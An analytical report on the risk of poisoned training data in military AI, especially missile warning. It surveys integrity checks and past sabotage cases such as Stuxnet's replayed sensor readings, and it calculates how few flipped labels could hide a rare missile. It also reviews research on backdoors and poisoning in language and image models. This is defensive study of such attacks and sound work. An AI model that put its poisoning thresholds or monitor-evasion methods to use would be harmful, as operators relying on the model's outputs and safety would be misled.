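The easiest way to detect a changed file is to compare its hash, a short string computed from the whole file, with the hash of the original. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash. If someone changes one label from "launch" to "not a launch", the hash will be completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file that keeps the original hash.

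A contractor could compute the hash when the reviewers approve the dataset, and store it where the people who edit the data cannot change it. Just before training, the training program would compute the hash again and stop if the two hashes differed. This takes little time even for a large dataset, and it covers every label, including those no reviewer looked at.

A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone first hashed it. If an intruder altered track D's label before then, the contractor would hash the altered file and certify the wrong label as genuine, and every later check would match. If the hash is stored beside the dataset, anyone who can edit both can also change the file later and replace the hash.

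A dataset that legitimately grows every week gets a new hash every week, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of tampering. The contractor then needs a version history that records each change, its time, the account that made it and the earlier value. An auditor can use the history to find, for example, which labels changed from "launch" to "not a launch" after the quality review.

For missile warning, that question might take an afternoon to answer, because real launches are probably rare enough in the training set that a person could check every one by hand. Rare classes may be the easiest to corrupt with a few edits, but they also take the least work to audit.

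A backup helps only if it predates the tampering. If a company keeps backups for 90 days and discovers in November that someone edited a dataset in February, every backup it still has contains the edit. Keeping a permanent copy of each approved version avoids this, provided the intruder cannot overwrite it.

A separate government copy is harder for someone inside a contractor's network to reach. This works well for raw sensor data, because the government usually has the original. But when a contractor creates the labels, the government has no copy to compare against until the first delivery, and someone may have changed the labels by then. The government could have a second team label a sample independently, at extra cost.

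The table applies these checks to a single altered label. The assumptions are that the contractor takes the hash after the quality review, the intruder cannot edit the hash or the history, and the government receives its copy just after the hash is taken.

| When the label changes | Hash | Version history | Government copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During labeling | Matches | Records one edit among thousands of normal ones | Contains the change |
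| After review, before the hash | Matches | Records an edit after approval | Contains the change |
| After the hash, before training | Does not match | Records an edit after approval | Differs |
| After training | Does not match | Records an edit after approval | Differs, and the current model is unaffected |

Training data is hardest to protect in its early stages, because no finished version exists yet. In *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Army Reserve officer Scott Pleasants names outside labeling services as one way for poisoned data to get in, but he gives no case of this happening to a military model. He wants defense buyers to require a verifiable chain of custody for training data, a record of who held it at each step. Fingerprinting the data at every handover could provide that record and would narrow down where a change occurred, but it could not show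 that the original labels were right.

### Classified data on separate networks

The best reason to doubt this route is that real missile-warning data are classified, and classified networks are separate from the internet and from a contractor's office network. The military's launch alert data are too highly classified to give to a startup's programmers, according to Payload's *Space Force Turns to TAP Labs To Bridge Tech Gaps*. SciTec's engineers work in classified spaces. Where the network is known, the thefts described earlier mostly involved unclassified email, shared drives and cloud services. A stolen email password would not connect an intruder to a machine that holds real launch tracks.

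This objection rules out the simplest scenario, in which someone breaks into a contractor's office network and relabels data from real missile launches. A cleared employee could still relabel the data from inside, but that is a different threat from the intrusions in the public record.

Separation is less effective against bad data that arrives in a legitimate delivery. Staff regularly move software and files from unclassified systems to classified ones. They can scan these transfers for malicious code, but such a scan would not catch a wrong label. The answer to the objection therefore depends on what developers make on unclassified systems and later move to classified ones.

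Some missile-warning development happens outside the operational system. In 2016 the military opened a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, where companies and universities could work with infrared data. It later added an unclassified area for developers without security clearances, according to the Space and Missile Systems Center's *SMC adds unclassified development space to Remote Sensing Data Lab*. Tools that users judged favorably could eventually move into missile-warning operations. Payload reported that the laboratory has also produced unclassified synthetic data so that companies can develop algorithms without seeing the real reports.

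An intruder could try to alter that synthetic data or a company's copy of it, but the effect would probably not last. Developers can compare a copy with the original or generate the data again, and they have good reason to test a program on real data before anyone relies on it. Outside Analytics won a $25 million task order for a platform on which nearly 40 participants could run their software on classified data. A wrong pattern from the synthetic data could survive only if later training failed to remove it and the tests failed to reveal it. That is possible for a rare missile type or a new sensor that has not yet produced real data, but the intruder would still be far from controlling the operational system.

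Intruders could also tamper with labeling software. A company may write its labeling tool on an ordinary network and then install it in a secure facility. An intruder who altered the tool on the ordinary network could make it save wrong labels without ever reaching the classified data. This would take more skill than altering a dataset directly. It is not public where Enabled Intelligence develops EI Engine or how the government checks it.

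Developers also adapt pretrained models from outside, which have already learned from large general datasets, to particular jobs. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reports that the Defense Department announced deals in May 2026 to bring AI systems from Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others onto its classified networks. Two months earlier, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* described a plan to go further and train commercial models on secret data inside approved data centers. These centers would protect the secret data, but they could not undo any tampering with the data the models had already learned from.

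There is no public evidence, though, that a general-purpose language model is used to decide whether an infrared track is a missile. A model that classifies tracks by a few dozen features may not need to be built on a pretrained one. Pretrained models are more common in image recognition, so this part of the reply applies better to Maven.

It is also not always clear which data belongs on the classified side. Existing guidance was written for documents and databases and does not adequately cover training data or trained models, according to the Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026). The paper, based on a presentation by JR Williamson, the security chief of the contractor Leidos, ranks data poisoning as a "high" risk, one level below "critical". The alliance is an industry group asking for new federal policy, and it cites no case of misplaced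 training data. Still, its members handle such data, and their uncertainty suggests that some companies may store it with less protection than it needs.

On September 3, 2026, the Department announced about 50 mobile secure facilities to bring more suppliers into classified work (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026, *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors*). These should reduce the need for unclassified substitutes, but they will also let more people access classified data in more places.

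The reply to the objection is fairly weak for missile warning. Everything in it that an outsider might alter is at least one step away from the real launch data, and developers would have a chance to catch the problem at that step. The reply is stronger for image recognition, where commercial satellite pictures are themselves useful training data. A contractor could label these pictures on an unclassified network and deliver them, along with any altered labels, for use on a classified one.

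## When intruders have altered data, and why they might

Intruders elsewhere have changed data or software and hidden the change, in two cases for years. Their targets included an Iranian uranium plant, a central bank and a software company. None of the known cases involved a military training set, but they show what access an alteration takes, what eventually exposes it and what the intruders wanted. Motive is a weak point in the argument that a government might tamper with missile warning, because few governments would gain from it.

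### False readings at an Iranian uranium plant

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. Reporters and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. A centrifuge's fast-spinning rotor can break if the gas pressure rises too far or the rotor's speed passes through certain ranges.

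The earliest known version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure inside centrifuges. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) found that it first waited for the plant to run steadily, which could take about 30 days. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that it then recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, closed valves so that gas built up, and replayed the recording in a loop. The control room's screens and automatic alarms received the old readings while the real pressure rose.

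A second version, from 2009, attacked the rotors' speed, raising it from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed the rotors almost to a stop and sped them up again. Langner found that this version suspended the plant's own control program and did not replay recordings as the first had, though most accounts of Stuxnet say it did. The last normal speed stayed in the controller's memory, so any screen that read the memory would have shown that speed.

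The plant's control systems were isolated from the internet, so the attackers went through people who had legitimate access. Someone had to install the first version by hand or carry it in on a USB stick. The second could spread by itself, and traveled on the laptops and USB sticks of contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's. Separate networks therefore do not stop a determined state, which weakens the argument that classified launch data are out of reach. But few intruders could match these attackers, who needed detailed knowledge of the plant and, Langner infers, tested the software on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas.

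Someone submitted the first version of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Stuxnet stayed hidden until 2010, when a little-known Belarusian antivirus company found the second version. By then it had spread well beyond Natanz and was using several Windows flaws unknown to Microsoft, which made it much more conspicuous. No public account describes anyone at Natanz noticing that the readings were false. Langner points out that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the rotors slow down if they had taken off their protective headsets.

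### Nuclear simulations with wrong answers

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne published *fast16*, the first public analysis of another sabotage program, which dates from 2005. It describes software that spread through an organization's network and corrupted the results of high-precision calculations. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of the software's targets as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, commercial programs that engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions.

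Fast16 acted only when a simulation involved high explosives and the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimeter, which uranium reaches only under the shock of an imploding nuclear weapon. It then lowered the pressure values in the results, even though the engineers had entered correct numbers into genuine software. In some versions the reduction grew with the density, so the graph would have had no sudden drop.

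This program is the closest known parallel to a backdoor in a military model because it behaved normally until a narrow condition appeared. Building it also required similar expertise. The developers had to know which equations the engineers would choose, and they wrote separate code for up to ten versions of the simulation software.

It is not clear how well the Fast16 sabotage worked. In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the physicist David Albright says that a reduction of 1 to 5% would probably not have looked unusual, and that the engineers would have blamed their design. Symantec is less sure, because changing one value without changing related values can produce inconsistencies that an expert would notice. Its researchers also found that the malware's developers had added support for an older version of the engineers' software after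 supporting a newer one. The engineers may have suspected a fault in the newer version and gone back to the older one, prompting the developers to target that version too.

The fast16 malware spread to other computers through weak or default administrator passwords, and it avoided computers that ran any of 18 security products. SentinelOne notes that the engineers could have exposed it by repeating a calculation on a separate system, but any other computer on the same network might have given the same wrong answer. A contractor would have the same problem if it kept the clean and working copies of a dataset on the same network.

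No one publicly explained fast16 until more than 20 years after it was written. Its name appeared in 2017 in a leaked set of NSA tools, on a list of software that American hackers were supposed to leave alone. Someone uploaded a sample to a malware-scanning site that October. A SentinelOne researcher found the sample in 2019, and he and a colleague eventually used AI to work out its purpose. It is unknown whether the victims ever found fast16. Albright considers Iran the likely target, and Zero Day reports evidence that the United States, Israel or another ally wrote it, but no government has confirmed either point.

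### A bank's records and a software update

In February 2016, thieves tried to move nearly $1 billion out of the Bangladesh central bank's account in New York and stole $81 million. They sent the orders from the bank's own computers through SWIFT, the network banks use for payment instructions, and tampered with the bank's records of what they had sent.

Banks typically keep a printed or electronic confirmation of each SWIFT message and a database entry. In a 2018 criminal complaint, the U.S. Department of Justice blamed hackers working for North Korea and said that the thieves used malware to interfere with both records, then used other malware to delete the evidence. BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* (2016) concludes that hiding the transfers would have given the thieves more time to launder the money.

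They had prepared for about a year. In January 2015 they sent bank employees emails from a supposed job applicant, with a link to a résumé, and at least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. From there they worked their way to the computers that handled SWIFT messages.

The thieves needed to fool the bank for only a few days, and their altered records did that. When a printer stopped producing confirmations, staff at first assumed it was an ordinary fault. But the thieves could alter only the Bangladesh bank's copy of the records. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held the account, had its own record of every order and had already asked about some of them. A government copy of a contractor's training data would offer the same kind of protection.

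In the SolarWinds attack of 2019 and 2020, hackers altered software instead of records. SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes a network-management program called Orion, which many federal agencies used. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's network by September 2019. They put a small program on the server where SolarWinds compiled Orion's source code. Each time compiling began, the program replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, then restored the original afterward.

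SolarWinds' programmers therefore saw clean source code, while the company signed an altered product with its genuine digital signature. About 18,000 customers installed it, beginning in March 2020, and the hackers used it to spy on a much smaller number, including nine federal agencies. The altered updates went unnoticed for about nine months, until the security company FireEye exposed the operation that December while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools.

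The SolarWinds hackers needed write access to the company's build server, not to the place where it stored its code. AI training has a similar weak point. Engineers usually run a script that converts an approved dataset into the format used for training, and an intruder who altered the script could change labels during the conversion. The approved dataset would still match its hash and its version history would show no edits, so the engineers would have to check the converted data as well.

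No victim in these four cases is publicly known to have discovered the alteration by comparing its own data or software with a clean copy. Stuxnet was discovered because it spread too widely, the altered bank records because a second bank had its own, and the SolarWinds alteration because a customer investigated a different theft. Outside researchers found fast16. An altered training set would produce fewer such clues because it does not spread, contact a server, or leave bank balances that don't add up.

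### The breach at Mercor

Mercor is a $10 billion startup that supplies training data to AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). In March 2026 hackers inserted malware into LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies, including Mercor, used to connect their programs to AI models. Mercor reported in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded data.

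The Record reported that the hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor over fears that the breach had exposed how leading AI companies train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

The confirmed harm at Mercor is theft. The hackers altered the software library that let them in, but Mercor's notice does not mention any change to training data. Mercor had little reason to mention one, since the notice was meant to tell people that someone had taken their personal information. The customers in these reports are commercial AI companies. If intruders had changed those companies' data, it could have affected the military only through a general-purpose model that the Defense Department later adopted.

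Mercor is still a useful case because its business resembles that of the companies that label data for the military. It shows that outsiders can get into a labeling company through software the company had good reason to trust. An intruder could copy a dataset in six days, but might not have time to understand it, choose the right labels and change them unnoticed without already knowing the format.

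### Intelligence warnings since 2015

American intelligence officials have long expected attackers to move from stealing data to changing it. In February 2015 James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, told Congress that future operations might manipulate information instead of deleting it or blocking access to it. He said officials, executives and investors would make worse decisions if they could not trust what they were reading. Admiral Michael Rogers, who then led the NSA, raised the same concern that year. Clapper was firmer in his 2016 assessment, saying that future operations would almost certainly put more emphasis on manipulating data.

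In joint guidance on AI data security published in May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and several allied agencies named maliciously modified training data as one of three main risks. The other two were weaknesses in the data supply chain and gradual changes in the data a model encounters.

Events since 2015 have only partly supported Clapper's warning. Intruders made hidden changes in both the Bangladesh theft and SolarWinds, but the thieves altered records to conceal the robbery and the Russians altered software to spy. Almost all publicly known intrusions into defense contractors are still thefts. Stuxnet and fast16, the two clearest cases of false data used as a weapon, began before the warning, and the most likely culprits are the United States and its allies.

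Governments hostile to the United States also prepare for more than spying. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had been inside the networks of American utilities and transportation companies, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis or war. Disrupting services is different from falsifying data, but the intrusions show that China will maintain access for years to prepare for an attack it may never need.

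### Why a spy might leave the data alone

A spy inside a contractor's network gets something useful from every new document. Changing a file puts that access at risk, because the edit may leave a log entry or cause an error that prompts an investigation. If the contractor finds the intruder, the spy loses both that access and any benefit from the tampering.

Any benefit from tampering is also delayed and uncertain. The contractor has to train a model on the altered data, the military has to adopt it, and the situation the tamperer had in mind has to occur. Until then, the tamperer may be unable to tell whether the edit worked. Stuxnet, by contrast, could monitor the centrifuges during an attack. But Langner notes that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have made the pressure attack useless. Retraining a model on new data could undo the effect of an edit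 just as easily.

Army Reserve officer Scott Pleasants sees the slowness as an advantage. He argues in Small Wars Journal that such sabotage looks like an ordinary software fault, and that a poisoned model can do damage for months or years without setting off an alarm. His example is an inspection model that passes defective parts. An attacker would benefit from that every day the model ran, whereas making a warning model miss a missile would help only on the day of a launch.

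Stuxnet shows how a government can weigh damage against secrecy. Its pressure attack could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but the software monitored the pressure closely and seems to have stopped short of that. Langner argues that a sudden disaster would have exposed the operation, and Iran could have recovered because it had about 5,000 spare centrifuges. Slow, puzzling failures would delay Iran about as long and make its engineers doubt themselves. That tactic suited a government that wanted to delay a program in peacetime.

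### An American argument for poisoning

The Lieber Institute article of June 2025 is the clearest public evidence that military professionals take data poisoning seriously as an option. In it, the Army lawyer Aaron Conti proposes that the United States treat data poisoning as covert action, which requires a formal decision by the president and notice to Congress. The poisoning could begin in peacetime, so that an adversary's reconnaissance and targeting models would already be unreliable when a war started.

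Conti argues that poisoning costs the attacker little and the defender a great deal. Although its effects are uncertain, he says the attacker gains even if the defender only suspects it. Commanders who distrust their targeting software might go back to slower human decisions, and a military that kept using a damaged model would make more mistakes.

Conti also concedes that China and Russia are developing ways to detect poisoned data, and that a poisoned system might kill civilians, for which the adversary could then blame the United States. He warns against saying that poisoning will "ensure misidentification" and prefers to say it may make misidentification more likely.

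The article gives Conti's own views, which the Lieber Institute does not endorse. An American officer has made this case in public, so planners in Beijing and Moscow have probably considered it too. That does not mean they would do it, however, and Conti does not discuss missile warning, where a mistake could start a nuclear war.

### Missed launches and false alarms

An intruder could change training labels so that a missile-warning model misses a certain missile. The intruder's government gains nothing from this unless it fires that missile, so this kind of tampering mainly suits a state that plans to strike first. In a nuclear attack, that state would be risking its survival on an edit that it could not test and that the latest retraining might have removed. Even if the tampering worked, American submarines at sea could still retaliate.

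A limited attack with conventional missiles is a more believable use. When Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Asad air base in Iraq in January 2020, American troops had enough warning to take shelter, and none died. A government planning a similar strike might value delaying the warning by a few minutes. It could probably use the trick only once, because the Americans would examine the model after the first missile it missed.

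Tampering that caused false alarms would be dangerous for the government behind it. If American commanders believed missiles were rising from its territory, they might prepare to strike back. The tamperer could instead mislabel heat sources in another country, but it would have little control over the crisis that followed. A government that wanted to start a war between two rivals might accept that risk, but most governments would not.

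### Trust, coercion and shared data

A government might also tamper with warning data to make American crews lose faith in their software, whether or not it planned a missile attack. Because false alarms far outnumber real events, crews who stopped trusting an automatic sorter would have to judge many more tracks themselves. The tampering could serve this purpose even if it were discovered. After Iran learned of Stuxnet, its engineers had reason to suspect sabotage behind every glitch, according to Zero Day. Global Security Review similarly argues that American deterrence would weaken if rivals came to see the AI that defense contractors use in weapons production as easy to manipulate.

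This motive is plausible, but tampering may be an inefficient way to pursue it. A foreign government could get some of the same effect by stealing a dataset and claiming to have altered it. The contractor would then have to disprove the claim, which would be quick if it had kept a hash and a clean copy, and slow or impossible otherwise.

Coercion has a similar limit, because a government must disclose its tampering to use it as a threat. In a crisis, it could reveal that it had corrupted one warning model and hint that it had corrupted others. But the Americans would then know where to look. They could withdraw the model, restore the data and rely on other sensors, so the threat would lose force within days or weeks.

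The most convincing motive involves other systems that use the same data. A foreign army has an obvious reason to hide its mobile missile launchers from American image-recognition models. Success would help it in almost any war, including one the other side started, and failure would probably not set off a nuclear alarm. Image labels are also easier to reach than launch data.

Tampering of that kind could affect missile warning by accident. The military uses infrared satellite data for missile defense and intelligence as well as for warning. A government might alter a shared set of infrared tracks so that American analysts misjudge a new missile's performance, without intending to hide a launch. If developers later trained a warning model on the same tracks, the model could learn the error.

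## What altered labels do to a trained model

The harm an intruder can do by altering training labels depends on which labels are changed. Random changes do little harm until there are thousands of them, but about a hundred changes to the labels of one rare type of missile could make a model miss it. A short calculation explains the difference. Experiments on text, images and sound support parts of the calculation and cast doubt on others, but none of them used missile-warning data.

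### How wrong labels shift the alarm threshold

Some launches and some fires look alike to an infrared sensor, so a launch model would normally give each detection a probability instead of a yes or no. The software raises an alarm when the probability is above a threshold that the developers choose. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. It is 0.5 if missing a launch is as bad as raising a false alarm, and 0.1 if missing a launch is nine times as bad.

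The calculation needs five symbols:

- x is a detection, described by the sensor's measurements.
- η(x) is the true probability that a detection with those measurements is a launch.
- ρ₁ is the share of launches that the intruder relabels "not a launch".
- ρ₀ is the share of other detections that the intruder relabels "launch".
- t is the alarm threshold.

Take 100 detections that look the same, of which 70 are launches, so that η(x) is 0.7. Suppose the intruder relabels 20% of the launches and 10% of the rest. Then 56 of the 70 launches keep the label "launch" and 3 of the 30 other detections gain it, which makes 59 in all. An ideal learner, with enough data and flexibility to match the labels exactly, would therefore give these detections a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.7. In general, it learns

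(1 − ρ₁)η(x) + ρ₀(1 − η(x))

The first term is the launches that keep their label, and the second is the other detections that gain it. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) gives the same formula in the form (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)η(x) + ρ₀, and credits the idea to 2015 work by Menon and colleagues.

The software still compares the learned probability with t, because nobody has told it that the labels are wrong. Solving for η(x) shows that it now raises an alarm only when

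η(x) > (t − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

This holds as long as ρ₀ and ρ₁ add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the model learns the same probability for every detection and the labels are useless. If they add up to more than 1, the model gives the lowest probabilities to the detections most likely to be launches.

In an invented training set of 100,000 detections, 10,000 are launches, and 200 of those launches are of a rare missile type. An intruder picks 2,000 launches at random and relabels them "not a launch", so ρ₁ is 0.2 and ρ₀ is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the model raises an alarm only if the true probability is above 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. It no longer raises an alarm for detections between 0.5 and 0.625, but it still does for an unmistakable launch, which gets a learned probability of 0.8. To prevent all alarms this way, the intruder would have to relabel half of the launches.

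### Relabeling one rare missile

Suppose the intruder instead relabels 101 of the 200 rare launches and changes nothing else. Only 99 of the 200 are still labeled correctly, so the model learns a probability of 0.495 for this missile and fails to detect it. The intruder has changed about 0.1% of the labels in the dataset, a twentieth as many as in the random case. The 2,000 random changes would have left about 160 of the rare launches correctly labeled, and the model would still have detected the missile.

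A single value of ρ₁ no longer describes the whole dataset, because the chance of a wrong label now depends on the type of missile. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers this more general case. The simple formula still works within the rare type, where ρ₁ is 0.505. To set off the alarm, a detection of this type would need a true probability above 0.5/0.495, which is impossible because that is more than 1.

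A lower threshold makes hiding a missile harder. At 0.1, the intruder has to relabel 181 of the 200 rare launches. But it also makes false alarms easier to cause. Suppose the dataset includes 200 fires of one distinctive kind, all labeled correctly:

| Labels changed | Share of dataset | Effect at threshold 0.5 | Effect at threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 launches at random | 2% | Required probability rises to 0.625 | Required probability rises to 0.125 |
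| 101 of the 200 rare launches | 0.1% | Misses the rare missile | Still detects it |
| 181 of the 200 rare launches | 0.18% | Misses the rare missile | Misses the rare missile |
| 21 of the 200 distinctive fires | 0.02% | No new alarms | False alarm for every such fire |

A missile-warning program would presumably set a low threshold for alerts, because missing a launch could be disastrous. A low threshold gives some protection against tampering meant to hide launches, which a government planning a strike would want, but it leaves the program more exposed to tampering meant to erode the crews' trust in their software through false alarms.

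An intruder also needs to change fewer labels if the rare missile has harmless lookalikes. If the sensor cannot distinguish 100 harmless detections from the missile's 200 launches, only 200 of the 300 similar detections are launches, and 51 changed labels are enough at a threshold of 0.5. The number falls further if launches are scarcer than in the example. At the Space Force's ratio of 1,200 false alarms to each real event, 100,000 detections would include about 83 launches of all types, and an intruder could relabel most of them with 42 changes.

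All these numbers rest on three assumptions. First, the model is flexible enough to treat a small group differently. If the rare missile flies much like a common one, a simpler model may treat the two as one group, and thousands of correct labels for the common missile would outweigh 101 wrong ones. Second, the sensor's measurements distinguish the rare type, since otherwise the model cannot learn a separate answer for it. Third, nothing else corrects the mistake, such as a second sensor or a fixed rule that sends every steep climb to an operator. Giving the rare missile extra weight in training would not help, because its wrong labels would gain as much weight as its right ones.

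### Poisoned documents in language models

The best-known recent experiments on how much poisoned data an attacker needs used language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make each model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase.

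Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but attacks with 250 worked at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made the largest models the hardest to poison.

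Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adjust a trained model with a smaller set of examples. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and an attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. They also point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, though researchers have studied that route less than poisoned web pages. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already shown in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could get malicious examples into popular datasets through web pages, though they knew of no real attack of that kind.

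The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor can be several times higher than 250. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs meant to plant a different backdoor, which makes an AI agent misuse its software tools. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

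Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that developers normally do. Later experiments on clean training had differing results. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor planted in the first stage of training can survive later clean training, more often in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a general slant, making models favor one answer over another without a hidden trigger. Clean training removed about 60% of the effect in the smallest model and more than 85% in the larger ones. A narrow hidden behavior may survive clean training better than a general slant because clean examples rarely involve it, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

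### Why 250 documents says little about a sensor model

The number of changed labels an intruder needs to corrupt a model depends on the dataset and on which labels are changed, so about 250 is not a general threshold. In the invented dataset of 10,000 launches, 250 random changes would hardly matter, but the rare missile has fewer than 250 examples, so an intruder could change the label on every one of them with fewer changes.

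The two results are consistent because they differ in whether clean examples contradict the poisoned ones. In the language-model experiments, the trigger phrase appeared only in poisoned documents, so billions of words of clean text contained no examples of a different response to it and did not dilute the poison. For the rare missile, 99 tracks still have the right label, and they directly contradict the 101 mislabeled ones.

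To protect itself by collecting more data, a contractor needs more correctly labeled tracks of the rare missile. Adding 50 would bring the correct labels to 149 out of 250, and a model retrained on the larger data set would detect the missile again at a threshold of 0.5. Another 90,000 wildfires would leave the intruder's task unchanged, as long as the fires do not resemble the missile. An intruder who expected the new missile tracks could change more than 101 labels, but someone would be more likely to notice.

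Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that language models became worse at predicting clean text as the corrupted share of their training data grew. Adding clean data therefore does protect against an attacker who only wants to make a model worse overall.

Experiments on small classifiers are also a better guide than the study by Souly's team for two simpler reasons. The study assumed an attacker who could write whole documents, while someone who edits labels can change only the answers. Its smallest model had 600 million parameters, whereas a program that sorts tracks by a few dozen features could be thousands of times smaller.

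### Tests on small groups

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced poisoning aimed at one subgroup of the data. The poisoned model fails on ordinary members of that subgroup without needing a trigger, as in the case of the rare missile.

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) contains both the theory behind the 101 labels and the best evidence against relying on it. The researchers proved that an attacker who flips more than half of a subgroup's labels can almost certainly make a learner misclassify that subgroup, provided the learner's answer for each example depends only on the example's subgroup. They then ran 1,626 poisoning experiments with models trained on real datasets, which consisted of a table of personal data, internet comments and photographs of celebrities.

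Small subgroups were hard to poison. In the comments, flipping two thirds of the labels in a subgroup of 5,541 lowered accuracy on it by an average of 79 percentage points. For a subgroup of 314, the average drop was 48 points, ranging from 2 points for the smallest model to 82 for a larger one. The smallest subgroups lost only about 4 points on average in the comments and 9 in the photographs, even though the attackers flipped most of their labels in the heavier tests. The models evidently did not treat those subgroups as separate, so the flexible-learner assumption did not hold.

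Models trained on the table of personal data were more vulnerable. The largest lost up to 80 points on a subgroup that made up 3% of the training set. Gupta and colleagues suspect this is because the traits defining each subgroup were columns in the table, whereas a model has to infer a person's age or hair color from a photograph. The Space Force's track sorter also works from a list of features, including speed and altitude. If those features set a rare missile apart, the sorter might behave more like the models trained on the table. But 200 tracks in 100,000 is 0.2%, far below 3%, so the rare missile might still be too small a group for the sorter to learn separately.

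In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) tested altered labels on a model that identifies vehicles by their sound. The dataset had about 9,600 recordings from road intersections in Melbourne, of which 84% were cars and less than 3% were trucks. Dahme relabeled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the dataset, as cars. The model then classified about 96% of trucks as cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks were so rare.

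The 96% figure is hard to trust. Dahme, a partner at a venture capital firm, is the only author, and some of the numbers are inconsistent. The training set held about 182 trucks, yet the largest test supposedly relabeled 192. The 48 changed labels covered only 26% of the trucks, too few to make an ideal learner mistake trucks for cars unless the two already sounded much alike. But Dahme reports that the clean model almost never confused them. A model that always answered "car" would have scored about 84%, so the clean model was not very good to begin with.

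Rarity may also help an attacker who plants a backdoor. *RPP* (2026), a paper about defenses, reports that poisoning 0.3% of a dataset can make a backdoor succeed more than 95% of the time when some classes are much rarer than others. Together, these experiments make a rare missile type a plausible target, but they do not show that 101 changed labels would be enough.

### Image models and hidden signals

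Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random label changes with backdoors. They trained three simple kinds of model, each time on 8,000 images of either handwritten digits or clothing. Giving 5 to 20% of the images random wrong labels lowered accuracy by at most about 7 percentage points. For a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, the loss was always less than 1 point. This is roughly what the calculation predicts, because the right label remains by far the most common for each kind of image.

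Khan and Abusaqer used a small white square in the corner of the image as the signal for the backdoor. The finished models put at least 96.7% of new images with the square into the attacker's chosen class, while their accuracy on ordinary images usually stayed close to normal. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) had made this kind of attack widely known by showing that a company hired to train a model could secretly build in a backdoor. But even the lightest attack Khan and Abusaqer tested altered 400 of the 8,000 images.

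An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing only the labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated an earlier attack of this kind on a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures. After they changed 1,500 labels, or 3%, the model classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when the pictures carried a faint wave pattern that had never appeared in its training images. Overall accuracy fell by about 3 points. When the signal was a small patch, the attack worked on only 32% of trucks in their test, compared with a published figure of 99.9%, so success depends a good deal on the details.

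This attack could suit an intruder who can edit labels but not sensor data. It requires a copy of the training images and the resources to train models on them, so the intruder would have to steal the dataset before tampering with it.

The results closest to military use are much weaker. They come from *AutoDetect*, a 2025 paper by Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organization. They collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, added a colored patch to some of them, changed the labels to "military truck", and trained two common object-detection models on the images. With 20% of the images poisoned, the patch fooled the model at most 10% of the time. With 40% poisoned, it worked up to 52% of the time, but the model's overall score dropped from 94 to about 72 out of 100, which any tester would notice.

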